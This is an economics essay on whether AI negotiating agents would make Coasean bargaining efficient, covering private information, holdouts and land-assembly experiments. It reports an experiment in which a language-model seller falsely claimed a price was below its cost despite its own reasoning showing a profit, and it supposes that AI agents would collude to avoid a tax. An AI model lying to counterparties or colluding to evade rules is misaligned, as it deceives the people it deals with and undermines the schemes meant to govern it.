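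Transaction costs did not cause this refusal. If the villagers' agents had known their principals well, they would have reported that about half of them were willing to take the waste without payment, and an opening bid from the government's agent would have driven away half of those supporters. Krier's separate mode of negotiation, with equal votes and no money, might suit such a case. But somebody would have to recognise the case before any agent named a price, because nothing in the survey suggests that withdrawing the offer would bring the lost supporters back.

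## Does cheap negotiation stop people from misstating what a deal is worth?

In the opening example, the factory's owner knows that the process is worth 100 to him, and the resident knows that the fumes cost her 60, but neither knows the other's number. Each can gain by misstating their own. She wants him to believe that the fumes cost her 90, so that he pays more for her consent. He wants her to believe that the process barely covers its costs, so that she settles for 65. If both overdo it, they make no deal and lose the surplus of 40.

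Krier expects AI agents to cut the cost of a negotiation to pennies. That would eliminate legal fees, but people would still have a reason to misstate what a deal is worth to them, because the price would still depend on what the other side believes, however fast the agents negotiate.

### Why each side exaggerates

Suppose the resident holds the right and names a single price, which the factory can take or leave. The harm to her is 60, and she knows only that the factory's gain is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. If she asks for 60, the factory accepts 40% of the time, but the payment only makes up for the harm. If she asks for 80, the factory accepts only 20% of the time, but she then comes out 20 ahead, or 4 on average. Asking for 70 or 90 would bring her 3 on average. So she asks for 80, and they miss a deal that could have helped both whenever the factory's gain is between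 60 and 80. An AI agent working for her would also ask for 80, and would probably find that figure more reliably than she could.

Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, makes the same point with the example of a beekeeper and an apple-grower. If the apple-grower offered a fee equal to everything an extra bee is worth to him, the beekeeper would accept whenever the fee covered her cost, and the outcome would be efficient. But he would then gain nothing from the deal, so he offers less, and sometimes the offer falls below her cost even when the bee is worth more to him than it costs her. If she names the fee, she has the same reason to set it too high.

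AI agents already misstate what a deal is worth to them. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated over a single good, with instructions to maximise their own gains. In one negotiation the seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the good at 26.6. Neither knew the other's number. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25. The seller replied that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34, although it had just worked out in its private reasoning that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6. The buyer's private reasoning shows that it took the claim seriously. The buyer then offered 26, but the seller turned that down too. They reached the limit of six messages without a deal, and both got nothing.

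Developers could perhaps build agents that never lie. That would rule out the false claim about cost, but an honest agent could still ask for 80 and decline to say what the fumes cost its principal, because asking for a price isn't a claim about cost. Preventing that too would require the agent to reveal her minimum acceptable payment to anyone who asked, and few people would want such an agent to negotiate for them.

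### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Taking or leaving a single price is a crude way to bargain, and a cleverer procedure might bring out the truth. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can do so completely. In their setting one person owns something that another may want to buy. Here the resident owns the right to clean air and the factory may want to buy her consent. They proved that no mechanism (a fixed rule that turns what the parties report into a decision and payments) can bring about every worthwhile deal, and only those, under these conditions:

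- Each party knows only its own value, and sees the other's as a random draw from a known range, unrelated to its own.
- The two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, so that a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Taking part is voluntary, so nobody joins who expects to lose by it.
- No outsider adds money, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

They also assumed that both parties care only about their average gain in money.

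The proof covers every form of haggling because of the revelation principle. If both parties play a procedure as well as they can, however long or fast it is, a trusted coordinator could get the same result by asking each of them in confidence for their true value and then playing the procedure for them exactly as they would have. Neither could gain by lying, because the coordinator would then play worse on their behalf. So some rule with honest reports can achieve whatever a procedure achieves. By examining only rules of that kind, Myerson and Satterthwaite covered all other procedures too, including those in which AI agents exchange a million messages.

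One rule removes the incentive to lie but needs money from outside the deal. Whenever the reported gain is larger than the reported harm, the factory pays an amount equal to the harm the resident reported, and the resident receives an amount equal to the gain the factory reported. Each party's report affects whether the deal happens but not the size of its own payment, so neither benefits from lying. But with a gain of 100 and a harm of 60, the factory pays 60 and the resident receives 100. Somebody else has to put in the missing 40, which is the whole surplus.

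Myerson and Satterthwaite work out a standard case that fits the fumes well. The factory's gain and the resident's harm are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If both parties knew both numbers, they would make a deal whenever the gain exceeded the harm. That happens half the time, and the gain is then larger by 1/3 on average, so the expected surplus is 1/6. The smallest outside subsidy that would bring about all these deals is also 1/6, as much as the deals are worth.

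Without a subsidy, the best possible rule allows a deal only when the gain exceeds the harm by at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, and the gain then exceeds the harm by 1/2 on average, so the expected surplus is 9/64, about 84% of the ideal. The parties miss 44% of the worthwhile deals but lose only 16% of the surplus, because the missed deals are the least valuable ones.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the factory's offer is at least as high as the resident's demand, they settle halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already worked out how rational players could behave in this game. The resident asks for two thirds of her harm plus 1/4, and the factory offers two thirds of its gain plus 1/12. A resident whose harm is 0.6 asks for 0.65. If the factory's gain is 1, it offers 0.75 and they settle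 on 0.70. If its gain is 0.8, it offers only about 0.62, so they make no deal and lose a surplus of 0.2.

Bargaining can fall short of the ideal and still be better than the alternatives. The table compares several arrangements for the same factory and resident. The surplus includes whatever the tax office or a broker receives.

| Arrangement | The process runs when | Expected surplus | Share of the ideal |
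|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers are visible | gain exceeds harm | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best possible bargaining procedure | gain exceeds harm by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Resident names one price | gain exceeds the midpoint between harm and 1 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Tax equal to the average harm | gain exceeds 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who seeks the most profit | gain exceeds harm by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

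The tax is deliberately crude. The tax office knows nothing about this resident, so it charges the harm that an average resident would suffer. The tax still does as well as letting the resident name her own price, and only nine percentage points worse than the best possible bargaining. If the tax office could measure her actual harm, the tax would score 100%, because the factory would weigh the true harm against its own gain, which no one else needs to know. But the office could not simply ask her, because a resident who receives none of the tax would report an enormous harm to stop the fumes.

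Agents need a broker to run the system through which they negotiate. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a profit-maximizing broker who controls the only channel will block many worthwhile deals to make more from the rest. Half of the ideal surplus is lost, and the broker keeps half of what remains.

Private information also makes it matter again who holds the right by default. If the factory holds it, the resident has to buy it, and the best rule lets her do so only when her harm exceeds the factory's gain by at least 1/4. The harm and the gain are within 1/4 of each other in 44% of cases, and in those cases the fumes continue if the factory holds the right and stop if the resident does. Kahneman and colleagues found that initial ownership matters because people dislike giving things up, but here it matters even for perfectly rational people who bargain for free.

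### What this means for Coase

Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, wrote that some economists draw large conclusions from the theorem about how little government should do, while others see it as a tautology: if people negotiate efficiently, the outcome will be efficient. He thought the theorem mattered only if efficient negotiation was likely. One can always rescue it by counting private information as a transaction cost, a "bargaining imperfection," but Farrell doubted that this was useful. It doesn't help Krier, whose agents reduce other transaction costs but don't show the factory's owner what the deal is worth to the resident.

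According to Maskin, Farrell also saw a definite role for government. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had designed a scheme that brings about every worthwhile deal without outside money, but some people would not join voluntarily because they expect to end up worse off than with no deal. A government can make them join. Compulsion is an awkward solution for Krier, because much of the appeal of bargaining is that nobody has to accept a deal they don't want.

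Maskin was less worried, arguing that the trouble comes from monopoly power rather than from externalities as such. With many beekeepers and many growers, no single person's exaggeration has much effect on the price, and trade at a market price captures nearly all the gains. Krier's delivery truck fits this reply fairly well. If it can choose among ten streets, households that ask too much will lose its business to another street. But a factory and the resident next door can bargain only with each other, so neither risks losing the deal to a competitor by exaggerating. Maskin's simplest case also requires that beekeepers can keep their bees away from growers who don't pay. Nobody can withhold clean air from neighbors who don't pay, so large groups face free-riding as well as private information.

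Two people can sometimes avoid the limit too. If everyone knows that the process is worth at least 70 to any factory and that the fumes never do a resident more than 50 worth of harm, a fixed price of 60 suits them all. Similarly, nobody has to discover exactly how much a woman in labour values a shortcut to hospital. The limit also depends on values being spread over the whole range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. If the price is set at 2 and both are free to refuse, they make every worthwhile deal. A street where households either have an asthmatic child or hardly notice the traffic might come close to this.

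Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, question the assumption that an extra pound means the same to people however much money they have. They show in a later version that two parties can trade efficiently despite private information if they dislike risk enough, or if becoming richer or poorer sufficiently changes how much they value what is being traded. This might allow a family to sell its right to clean air for twenty years efficiently, but it does little for a fee of a few pence per truck, because the fee leaves nobody noticeably richer.

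Even where the theorem applies, the loss from private information may be tolerable. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value, a fixed price secures at least half of the possible gains. It also gives people no reason to exaggerate, because nothing they say can change the price. In the fumes example, a fixed price of 1/2 would yield 75% of the possible gains. Krier's clean air fee may work better as a posted price than as a negotiated one.

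### Car dealers, eBay and a laboratory

How much people lose in practice is hard to measure, because an outsider doesn't know what a deal was worth to either side and so can't tell whether a failed deal was worth making. According to VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations*, nearly all empirical studies of bargaining assume that it is efficient.

Larsen (2014), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, got around this by studying auctions where American dealers trade used cars with one another. If the highest bid for a car falls short of the seller's secret reserve price, the two dealers can bargain. The bids and reserve prices indicate roughly how much dealers value the cars. The dealers can contact each other easily, and they bargain for a living. Even so, in 17–24% of the pairs, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but they failed to trade. These failures lost 12–23%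 of the available gains.

Private information explains only part of this. The published version of Larsen's study, which draws on about 265,000 negotiations, compares what the dealers achieved with the ideal and with the best that any procedure could achieve under Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit. The ideal and the best achievable result were close together, and the dealers fell short of both. So in this market the limit itself causes only a small loss, much less than the 16% in the standard case, and most of the loss comes from how people bargain.

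AI agents could in principle recover that part of the loss, which helps Krier's case. *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, compares the employees who mediate such negotiations by telephone. The best were 22% more likely to close a deal than the weakest, because they helped dealers agree faster, not because they pressed people to keep going when they disagreed. An AI mediator that matched the best employees on every call would be a real improvement.

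Ordinary consumers do worse than dealers. On eBay, buyers can make offers on some items instead of paying the listed price, and the seller can accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimate that for the median product, 37% of negotiations end without a deal even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. They inferred these values from the offers that buyers and sellers made, accepted and refused, so they calculated how much the estimate could vary under weaker and stronger assumptions about behaviour.

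eBay had already made it very easy to find a partner and make an offer, and more than a third of worthwhile deals still failed. But an eBay buyer who gives up can often get the same thing from another seller, so a failed negotiation may do less harm than that figure suggests. The resident has only one factory next door, so she loses more if the talks fail, though that may also make her try harder to reach a deal.

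*An experimental study of the effect of private information in the Coase theorem* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) tested the theorem in a two-person bargaining game. Some pairs knew each other's values and some did not. The pairs with private information reached significantly less efficient outcomes, and negotiations often broke down, which the Coase theorem does not predict. According to an earlier version of the study, theory predicts that private information biases outcomes toward whatever would happen without a deal, as with the factory and the resident. McKelvey and Page concluded that a generalised version of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem predicted the results better than Coase's.

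This seems to contradict Hoffman and Spitzer's 1982 experiment, in which nearly all pairs found the best outcome even when each student saw only their own payments. But those students could talk face to face, and most probably told each other the truth. McKelvey and Page ran their game on computers, which may have made it easier to bluff. If honesty explains the difference, a well-meaning neighbour might do better negotiating in person than sending an agent told to get the best price.

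### Facts that an agent could prove

AI agents could prove a fact without handing over the evidence, which people find very hard to do. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an old problem about inventions. An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, and a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. In the paper's model, AI agents for both sides meet inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The agents can check how good the invention is and settle a price there, and the buyer doesn't get the invention just because his agent has seen it. The arrangement still works over a wide range of agent errors if the buyer's agent has a capped budget and the seller's agent has a minimum price.

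A family could use the same method to show that it has an asthmatic child. Its agent would present the medical record inside the sealed environment, and the truck's agent would learn only that a child on the street has the diagnosis. A factory could use its accounts to prove that a filter would cost at least a certain sum. Each such fact narrows the range of values the other side has to consider, and once the ranges stop overlapping, Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit no longer applies. Silence would also be informative, because if a factory could easily prove that its profits are small and chooses not to, the resident may guess that they are large.

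But a medical record doesn't show how much the family minds. If two families have children with the same diagnosis, one might accept £5 a day to put up with the trucks and the other £500, and no document would show which family was which. Sealed hardware processes whatever figure it is given, true or false. It can act as the trusted coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, who keeps both reports secret and charges nothing. That helps people who are afraid to reveal their numbers to the other side, but it doesn't raise the 84%, because Myerson and Satterthwaite already assumed such a coordinator when they derived their limit.

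Krier's personal advocate would build a model of the person it represents, and the sealed environment could read that model instead. But even if the model were accurate, people would then have a reason to exaggerate to their own agents. For example, a resident who expects a factory next door could spend a month complaining to her agent about smells. Past behaviour is harder to fake. A family that has bought an air purifier for every bedroom has shown that it cares about clean air, but to prove the purchases it would have to give a program access to its bank records.

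Companies can generally prove more than people can, because much of what they care about appears in their accounts. Suppose the factory proves that its gain is 100. The resident can then ask for 99 whenever she values the harm from the fumes at less than that, so every deal with a surplus above 1 goes through. She also takes all but 1 of the surplus. Proof from one side can therefore make bargaining efficient, but the factory has good reason not to offer it unless the two have first agreed how to divide the surplus.

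An agent can also make the problem worse by proving what its instructions are. The resident could forbid her agent to accept less than 80, then let the factory verify that instruction. The factory would have real proof of the agent's limit, even though the harm is only 60. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) raises a similar possibility for business purchasing, where a built-in check on profit might act as a credible commitment. If both sides restrict their agents this way, there may be no price that both agents can accept.

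### What the proof has to cover

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) studies this in a mathematical model where shops' agents set a personal price for each customer and customers' agents decide whether to buy. The paper is purely theoretical, but it shows how proof can fail to solve the problem. In the fumes example, suppose both sides accept that the factory should keep 20% of what the process is worth. The resident's agent estimates that it is worth 100 and asks for 80. The factory's agent estimates 90 and will pay no more than 72. Both agents follow the same rule in good faith, but they make no deal because their estimates differ.

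The resident's agent needs evidence about what the process earns, not proof that it applied the rule correctly, which nobody disputes. More generally, Xie finds that verification can recover a lost deal only if it covers the point in dispute. He distinguishes proof of what a principal authorised, proof that an agent followed its declared rule, and records that link feedback to a particular transaction. None of these establishes what something is worth to somebody. However, a buyer's agent might be able to prove that its limit is below some figure without revealing its principal's full valuation.

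Verification can still be valuable in Xie's model because it changes how people instruct their agents. When a customer can't check what the shop's agent is doing, she gives her own agent strict limits, and the shop gains little by holding back. If the shop can prove that its agent is following a restrained rule, she can loosen those limits. In one numerical example, proof leads both sides to choose more accommodating instructions, and the shop's payoff rises from about 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof, including a small benefit from the customer's goodwill in later sales. Likewise, a resident who could verify that the factory's agent couldn't use her medical data against her might give her own agent more freedom to make a deal.

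The parties can't be relied on to supply the right amount of proof. Xie shows that sellers provide too little when much of the benefit goes to buyers, who no longer have to check for themselves, and too much when the proof mainly serves to justify a higher price. For example, a factory would be more willing to pay to certify that its filters are expensive than to certify its profits.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports a test of software that checks AI agents' conduct while they negotiate. The software made results more consistent from one negotiation to the next, but raised average efficiency less than its designers had expected.

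### When agents know each other's values

Coase's argument suggests that agents should reach the efficient outcome if the problem of proof were solved and each knew exactly what a deal was worth to the other side. Erdogan and colleagues tested this on ten language models, and the results depended heavily on the rules of the market.

In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each tried to trade one unit. All six named a price at the same time and could not revise it. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. Each pair traded at the midpoint between their prices if the bid at least matched the asking price. In one version, the agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. In another, they also knew everyone's exact values and costs.

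The exact numbers lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% of the possible gains to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7 from 97.4% to 62.1%. GPT-5.1 fell less, from 98.9% to 91.0%, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash improved. The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the bids no longer reached the asking prices. A seller who knows that a buyer values the good at 80 is tempted to ask for 75, while the buyer, who knows that it cost the seller 20, is tempted to bid 25. If both do so, they miss a trade worth 60. With exact numbers, sellers of every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and the losses were largest in the markets with the most to gain.

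This is weaker evidence against Krier than it looks, because agents that can exchange thousands of messages would seldom have to settle everything with one simultaneous bid. Erdogan and colleagues' other bargaining experiment, in which one buyer and one seller take turns, is much closer to the case of the factory and the resident. Every deal creates the same total gain whatever the price, so efficiency depends only on whether the two agree. With four messages, pairs of GPT-5.1 agents agreed 70% of the time when they knew only that some price would benefit both, and 93% of the time when they knew each other's exact numbers. With six messages, Grok 4.7's rate rose from 80% to 100%.

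The lower figures are more informative. All these agents knew for certain that a worthwhile deal existed, and they could negotiate at no cost, yet between a fifth and a third of the pairs failed to reach a deal. Not knowing the size of the surplus was enough to make them hold out too long. A secure program that reveals to two agents only that a deal is possible would leave them in the same position.

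When the agents knew the exact numbers, they reached agreement but divided the surplus very unevenly. A Grok 4.7 seller received 98.7% of the surplus when it made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. Longer conversations made the division more even for several other models. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might change these results.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator instead of the negotiators. In a separate game, two agents exchanged quantities of two goods, and a third copy of the same model, told to maximise the total gain, proposed a trade that each agent could privately accept or reject. When the mediator had both sides' exact values, it came close to the maximum. When it had only rankings or less, the agents did better by talking to each other directly. This supports Forethought's proposal for a neutral mediator.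 But the experimenters supplied the true values, whereas a mediator between a real factory and resident would have to get them from two parties who both gain by exaggerating.

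## What happens when many people must agree?

A factory and the resident next door can lose part of their surplus because each hides what a deal is worth to them. Krier's boldest example has 10,000 residents, which adds other problems. If every resident has a right to clean air, the factory needs all of them to consent, and any one of them can hold out for a larger share. If the factory has the right to emit, the residents must pool money to pay it to stop, and each would rather free-ride on the others' payments.

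### Holdouts and free-riders

Suppose the residents hold the right. The process is worth 60 to the factory for each resident nearby, and each resident's harm is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. The average harm is 50, so with many residents the process is almost certainly worth running. The factory offers each resident 60, the most it can pay without losing money, and goes ahead only if they all accept.

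| Residents | Chance that the process is worthwhile | Chance that all accept 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 36% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 99% | almost nil |

The deal in this example fails even though nobody lies, because somebody in a large group nearly always suffers more than 60. The factory could try to pay more to those who suffer more, but it would have to ask them how much they suffer, and everyone would have a reason to say 100.

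Rob (1989) analysed this case in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*. As Goldlücke and Schmitz (2018) describe his assumptions, everyone cares only about their average gain in money, and the party that wants the deal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each resident's harm is known only to that resident and is unrelated to the others'. As the number of residents grows, their exaggerated claims prevent production, because the factory can't compensate them all and still make a profit. The result is too little pollution, whereas the usual concern about externalities is too much.

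In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved a more general result about proposals that need everyone's agreement, when each person privately knows what the proposal is worth to them. If these values are independent, then under very mild conditions, the chance that the group approves an efficient proposal falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that the proposal is efficient.

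The proof covers every bargaining procedure, including any that AI agents might use. In a group of 10,000, one resident's claim hardly affects whether the deal goes through. If she suffers 20 and claims 100, she takes almost no risk of losing the deal and could collect an extra 80. She will report honestly only if she is paid as much as someone who really suffers 100. The factory would therefore have to pay everyone 100, but the process is worth only 60 per resident. If it were worth more than 100 per resident, the factory could pay everyone 100, and no one would gain by exaggerating.

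*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) explains what happens if the factory holds the right instead. Suppose the fumes cost each of 10,000 residents 6, and the process is worth 40,000 to the factory. If each resident paid the factory 4 to stop, the residents would gain 20,000 in total. But a resident who pretends not to mind the fumes saves 4 and shrinks the fund by only 1/10,000. The larger the group, the less she risks by pretending, while the saving stays the same. In a large enough group, everyone has a reason to pretend, so the fund falls short and the fumes continue.

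Both arguments assume that residents' harms are unrelated, which is doubtful for fumes. If one household on a street coughs all winter, its neighbours probably do too. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows that when harms are related, a mediator can still reach the efficient outcome in a large group by checking each claim against the others. In his simplest scheme, people who claim to suffer badly get money only if every other resident makes the same claim. Someone who hardly suffers thinks it very unlikely that all the others will claim to suffer badly, so she gains nothing by lying.

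Under the payment scheme, however, a resident who does suffer badly will nearly always get nothing, and very rarely an enormous sum. People who care only about their average gain would accept this, but a family with an asthmatic child would probably refuse. The mediator also needs large reserves, because its payments match its income only on average. The cross-checking is more promising. If agents could share readings from air monitors or prove a diagnosis, residents would find it much harder to exaggerate.

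### Staying out of the talks

Groups can fail even when nobody has any secrets. Suppose a filter for the factory's chimney costs 45 and ten households would each gain 10 from it. Together they would gain 100, so they should buy it. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked an earlier stage of voluntary agreements, in which each household decides whether to take part. Only those who take part then bargain, and Dixit and Olson assume they bargain perfectly.

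Five households are enough to buy the filter, at 9 each. If eight turn up, they will buy it, but any one of them would have done better to stay at home and breathe the same air for free. If exactly five turn up, none of them can leave without losing the filter. Each pays 9 for a gain of 10, while the other five households gain 10 for free, so every household would prefer to be among those who don't pay. Suppose the households can't coordinate and each turns up with the same probability. A household is indifferent between turning up and staying at home when that probability is about 11%, and five or more then turn up about once in 400 tries.

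In Dixit and Olson's model, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient outcome disappears with even very small transaction costs. This is a problem for a proposal that relies on making those costs small. An AI agent can attend every meeting at almost no cost, but its principal may still be better off if it doesn't attend.

People in laboratories free-ride less than this. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports that outcomes in a test of Dixit and Olson's game were less than fully efficient but better than the two had predicted, especially in larger groups. Letting people talk beforehand made little difference. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that groups often came close to the best possible result when everyone had to take part in negotiations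 over a lowest common denominator.

Bargaining can fail even over goods that, unlike clean air, can be withheld from people who don't pay. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives the example of two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each family gains 8. If one family refuses to join in and plans to buy access later, the other will buy the poor cable alone and sell access for 10, for a gain of 5. The family that refused gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by joining, so the island ends up with the worse cable. The published version, *Confining the Coase Theorem* (Paltseva and Ellingsen), uses a different model of negotiation and finds that two parties always reach an efficient outcome, but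 that with more than two, voluntary participation can still make an efficient outcome impossible.

Groups of three or more can also have trouble agreeing on how to divide the gains. Suppose three neighbours can gain 40 by acting together, and any two of them can gain 30 without the third. However they divide the 40, some pair gets less than 30 and would do better to break away. Economists call this an empty core. According to *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025), Coase replied that such examples had not changed his views. He had a point, since people may still agree even when no division is stable. But AI agents that can regroup almost instantly might find it harder than people do to stop looking for a better offer.

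### Experiments with land

Economists have studied the need for everyone's consent most closely in land assembly. A developer needs several adjoining plots, and each is of little use without the rest, so any one owner can stop the project by refusing to sell. Each of Krier's homeowners can block a deal in the same way.

In experiments, people reach agreement much more often than the theory for large groups suggests. *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reports that attempts to assemble land failed in 9.8% of cases on average in earlier experiments, with rates ranging from zero to 59.4%. Owners often asked for more than their plots were worth to them, and those who held out earned more. Holding out often delayed agreement. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that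 people bargained more aggressively at first when they had several rounds, but nearly all the exchanges eventually took place. However, these experiments used small groups, and the theory is about what happens as groups grow.

DeSantis and colleagues' own experiment went worse. Each buyer faced four owners, who could chat among themselves. Each plot was worth between $100,000 and $150,000 in play money to its owner. The buyer could make up to five rounds of offers, and each extra round cost 5% of the buyer's earnings. Buyers assembled the land in only half the cases where it was worthwhile, and the groups captured 41% of the possible gains. Nearly half the owners refused an offer above what their plot was worth to them. Buyers lost money in 19 of the 30 negotiations, partly because they had to pay for any plots they had agreed to buy, even if they failed to get the rest.

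An AI agent could easily avoid that last problem by signing contracts that take effect only when every owner has signed. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* reports that contracts without this condition increase delay and failure. It also reports that when any seller had an advantage, it was the first to bargain, which casts doubt on the common belief that the last owner to sell does best. In another experiment that DeSantis and colleagues describe, conditional contracts did about as well as giving the buyer the power to force a sale, although all the participants knew what the land was worth to each other.

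Buyers as well as owners can cause bargaining to fail. In Winn and McCarter's (2016) *Who's Holding Out?*, one buyer negotiated with two sellers. In the published results, they lost 18.8% of the available surplus, much of it because buyers made low offers. When buyers could force a sale, the loss was 19.4%, because both sides spent money fighting over the price and some buyers took land that the sellers valued more. Competition reduced the loss to 10.1% when the buyer could turn to a less valuable plot elsewhere. Krier's delivery truck has the same advantage because it can choose among streets.

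### Krier's bargaining club

In Krier's bargaining club, each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it price for the developer. Krier argues that members then do best by reporting honestly. Overstating their minimum risks losing the deal and doesn't raise their payment, because everyone gets a "common clearing price".

Suppose Ann would accept 10, Bob 20 and Carol 30 to allow a building that is worth 75 to the developer. The harm adds up to 60, so there is a surplus of 15. If each of them gets what they ask for, each has a reason to ask for more than they would accept. Ann can ask for 20 and the developer will still build. But if all three ask for an extra 10, the total is 90 and the developer won't build.

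Krier's common price avoids this for Ann and Bob, whose figures don't affect it. But to satisfy everyone, the price must be at least 30, because Carol won't accept less. Three payments of 30 come to 90, which is more than the building is worth, so a worthwhile project fails even though everyone was honest. Carol could also gain by overstating her figure. If the building were worth 100, she could enter 33 and all three would get 33.

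The subsidised rule that would keep the factory and the resident honest also works for groups. The rule, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, pays each owner the most they could have asked for with the deal still going ahead. Bob and Carol together need 50, so Ann gets the remaining 25 of the 75. Likewise, Bob gets 35 and Carol gets 45. The owners receive 105 in total, but the developer pays only the total reported harm of 60, so somebody else has to supply the other 45. This shortfall is three times the surplus, and with 10,000 owners it would be 10,000 times the surplus.

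| Rule | Owners need or receive | Developer pays | Does he build? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets what they ask | 60 if honest | 60 if honest | only if padding is modest | padding pays |
| All get the highest figure | 90 | nothing | no | a worthwhile project dies |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 105 | 60 | yes | an outsider must add 45 |
| Majority vote on 22 each | 66 | 66 | yes | Carol loses 8 |

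Under the majority vote, Ann and Bob accept the developer's offer of 22 each and outvote Carol. The developer gains 9, Ann gains 12 and Bob gains 2, but Carol receives 22 for something she wouldn't have sold for less than 30.

Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro (2016) show in *Efficiency and Property Rights in Land Assembly* that no rule can bring about every worthwhile sale if honesty must always be an owner's best policy, no owner may lose, and no outsider adds money. Better software can't remove this limit. The best rule that meets those three conditions fixes each owner's share of the price in advance and lets any owner refuse the sale.

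Whether everyone accepts can depend on how the money is shared. If Ann, Bob and Carol split 75 equally, each gets 25 and Carol refuses. If Ann gets a sixth, Bob a third and Carol half, they get 12.5, 25 and 37.5, and all of them accept. But someone has to set these shares without asking the owners, who would exaggerate to get more. Software might estimate the shares from the distance to the site or the size of the windows facing it. This would be a better use of AI than collecting everybody's minimum.

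Grossman and colleagues tried these rules on groups of nine students. Each student owned a plot worth between 0 and 20 to them, and the offers for all nine plots together averaged about 180, roughly twice the plots' total value to their owners.

| What a sale requires | Share of possible gains captured |
|---|---|
| All nine accept their fixed share | 45% |
| Five of nine accept their fixed share | 98% |
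| The offer covers what all nine ask for | 80% |

When five votes were enough, some owners received less than their plots were worth to them, and these losses came to about 7% of the possible gains. Under the third rule, each owner got what they had asked for plus an equal share of whatever was left over. Owners gained by asking for more than their plots were worth to them, and 58% of the students always did so, but the offers were usually large enough to cover the inflated requests.

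The 45% figure understates how well Krier's club can do, because the experimenters drew the shares at random and some owners were due almost nothing. With equal shares and honest owners drawn from the same ranges, the club would capture more than 90% of the gains. It can do well when neighbours are much alike and the project is worth far more than the harm. But a larger club is more likely to include someone near the top of the range, and everybody then gets that person's price. In this experiment the top of the range was twice the average, so a very large club would reject nearly every project worth less than twice the harm. The problem could be worse on a real street, where one household might want a hundred times the average.

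### Taxing the asking price

Krier has two further safeguards against absurd prices. The first is an "option fee", which he compares to a tax associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. Owners regularly pay a percentage of the price they claim for their property, so a homeowner who claims $10 million is taxed on $10 million. This discourages her from naming too high a price. In the full version of the scheme, she must also sell to anyone who offers her price, which discourages her from setting it too low.

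To keep an owner honest about her price, the tax rate has to match the yearly chance of a sale. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a developer will want her house. If she raises her price by $1,000, she gains $1,000 when he comes, or $100 a year on average. A 10% tax on the extra $1,000 cancels that gain, so she has no reason to overstate. If the tax is only 2%, she pays $20 a year for an average gain of $100, so she benefits from raising her price until it starts to deter developers. But a 10% tax would take the most from people who love their homes. If the house is worth $500,000 to her, she would pay $50,000 a year, even if she is honest and no developer ever comes.

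DeSantis and colleagues tested such a tax on groups of four owners. Even with the tax, 94% of the owners declared more than their plots were worth to them. Yet 83% of the worthwhile projects went ahead, compared with 50% without the tax, and the groups captured 92% of the possible gains instead of 41%. A computer bought the land whenever the four prices added up to less than its value, so there was no haggling and no buyer gave up. The owners' overstatements were usually small compared with the gains. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the single round of binding prices, which AI agents could use without any tax.

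AI agents could also collude to avoid this tax. Each owner's tax depended on the chance of a sale, which fell as the other owners raised their prices. Four honest owners with plots worth $125,000 each would have owed $93,750 apiece. If all four had instead declared prices too high for any buyer to pay, there would have been no chance of a sale and therefore no tax. Only three of the thirty groups discussed the tax advantages of colluding, and only one realised that it could avoid the tax altogether, but four AI agents given the formula would probably see this at once.

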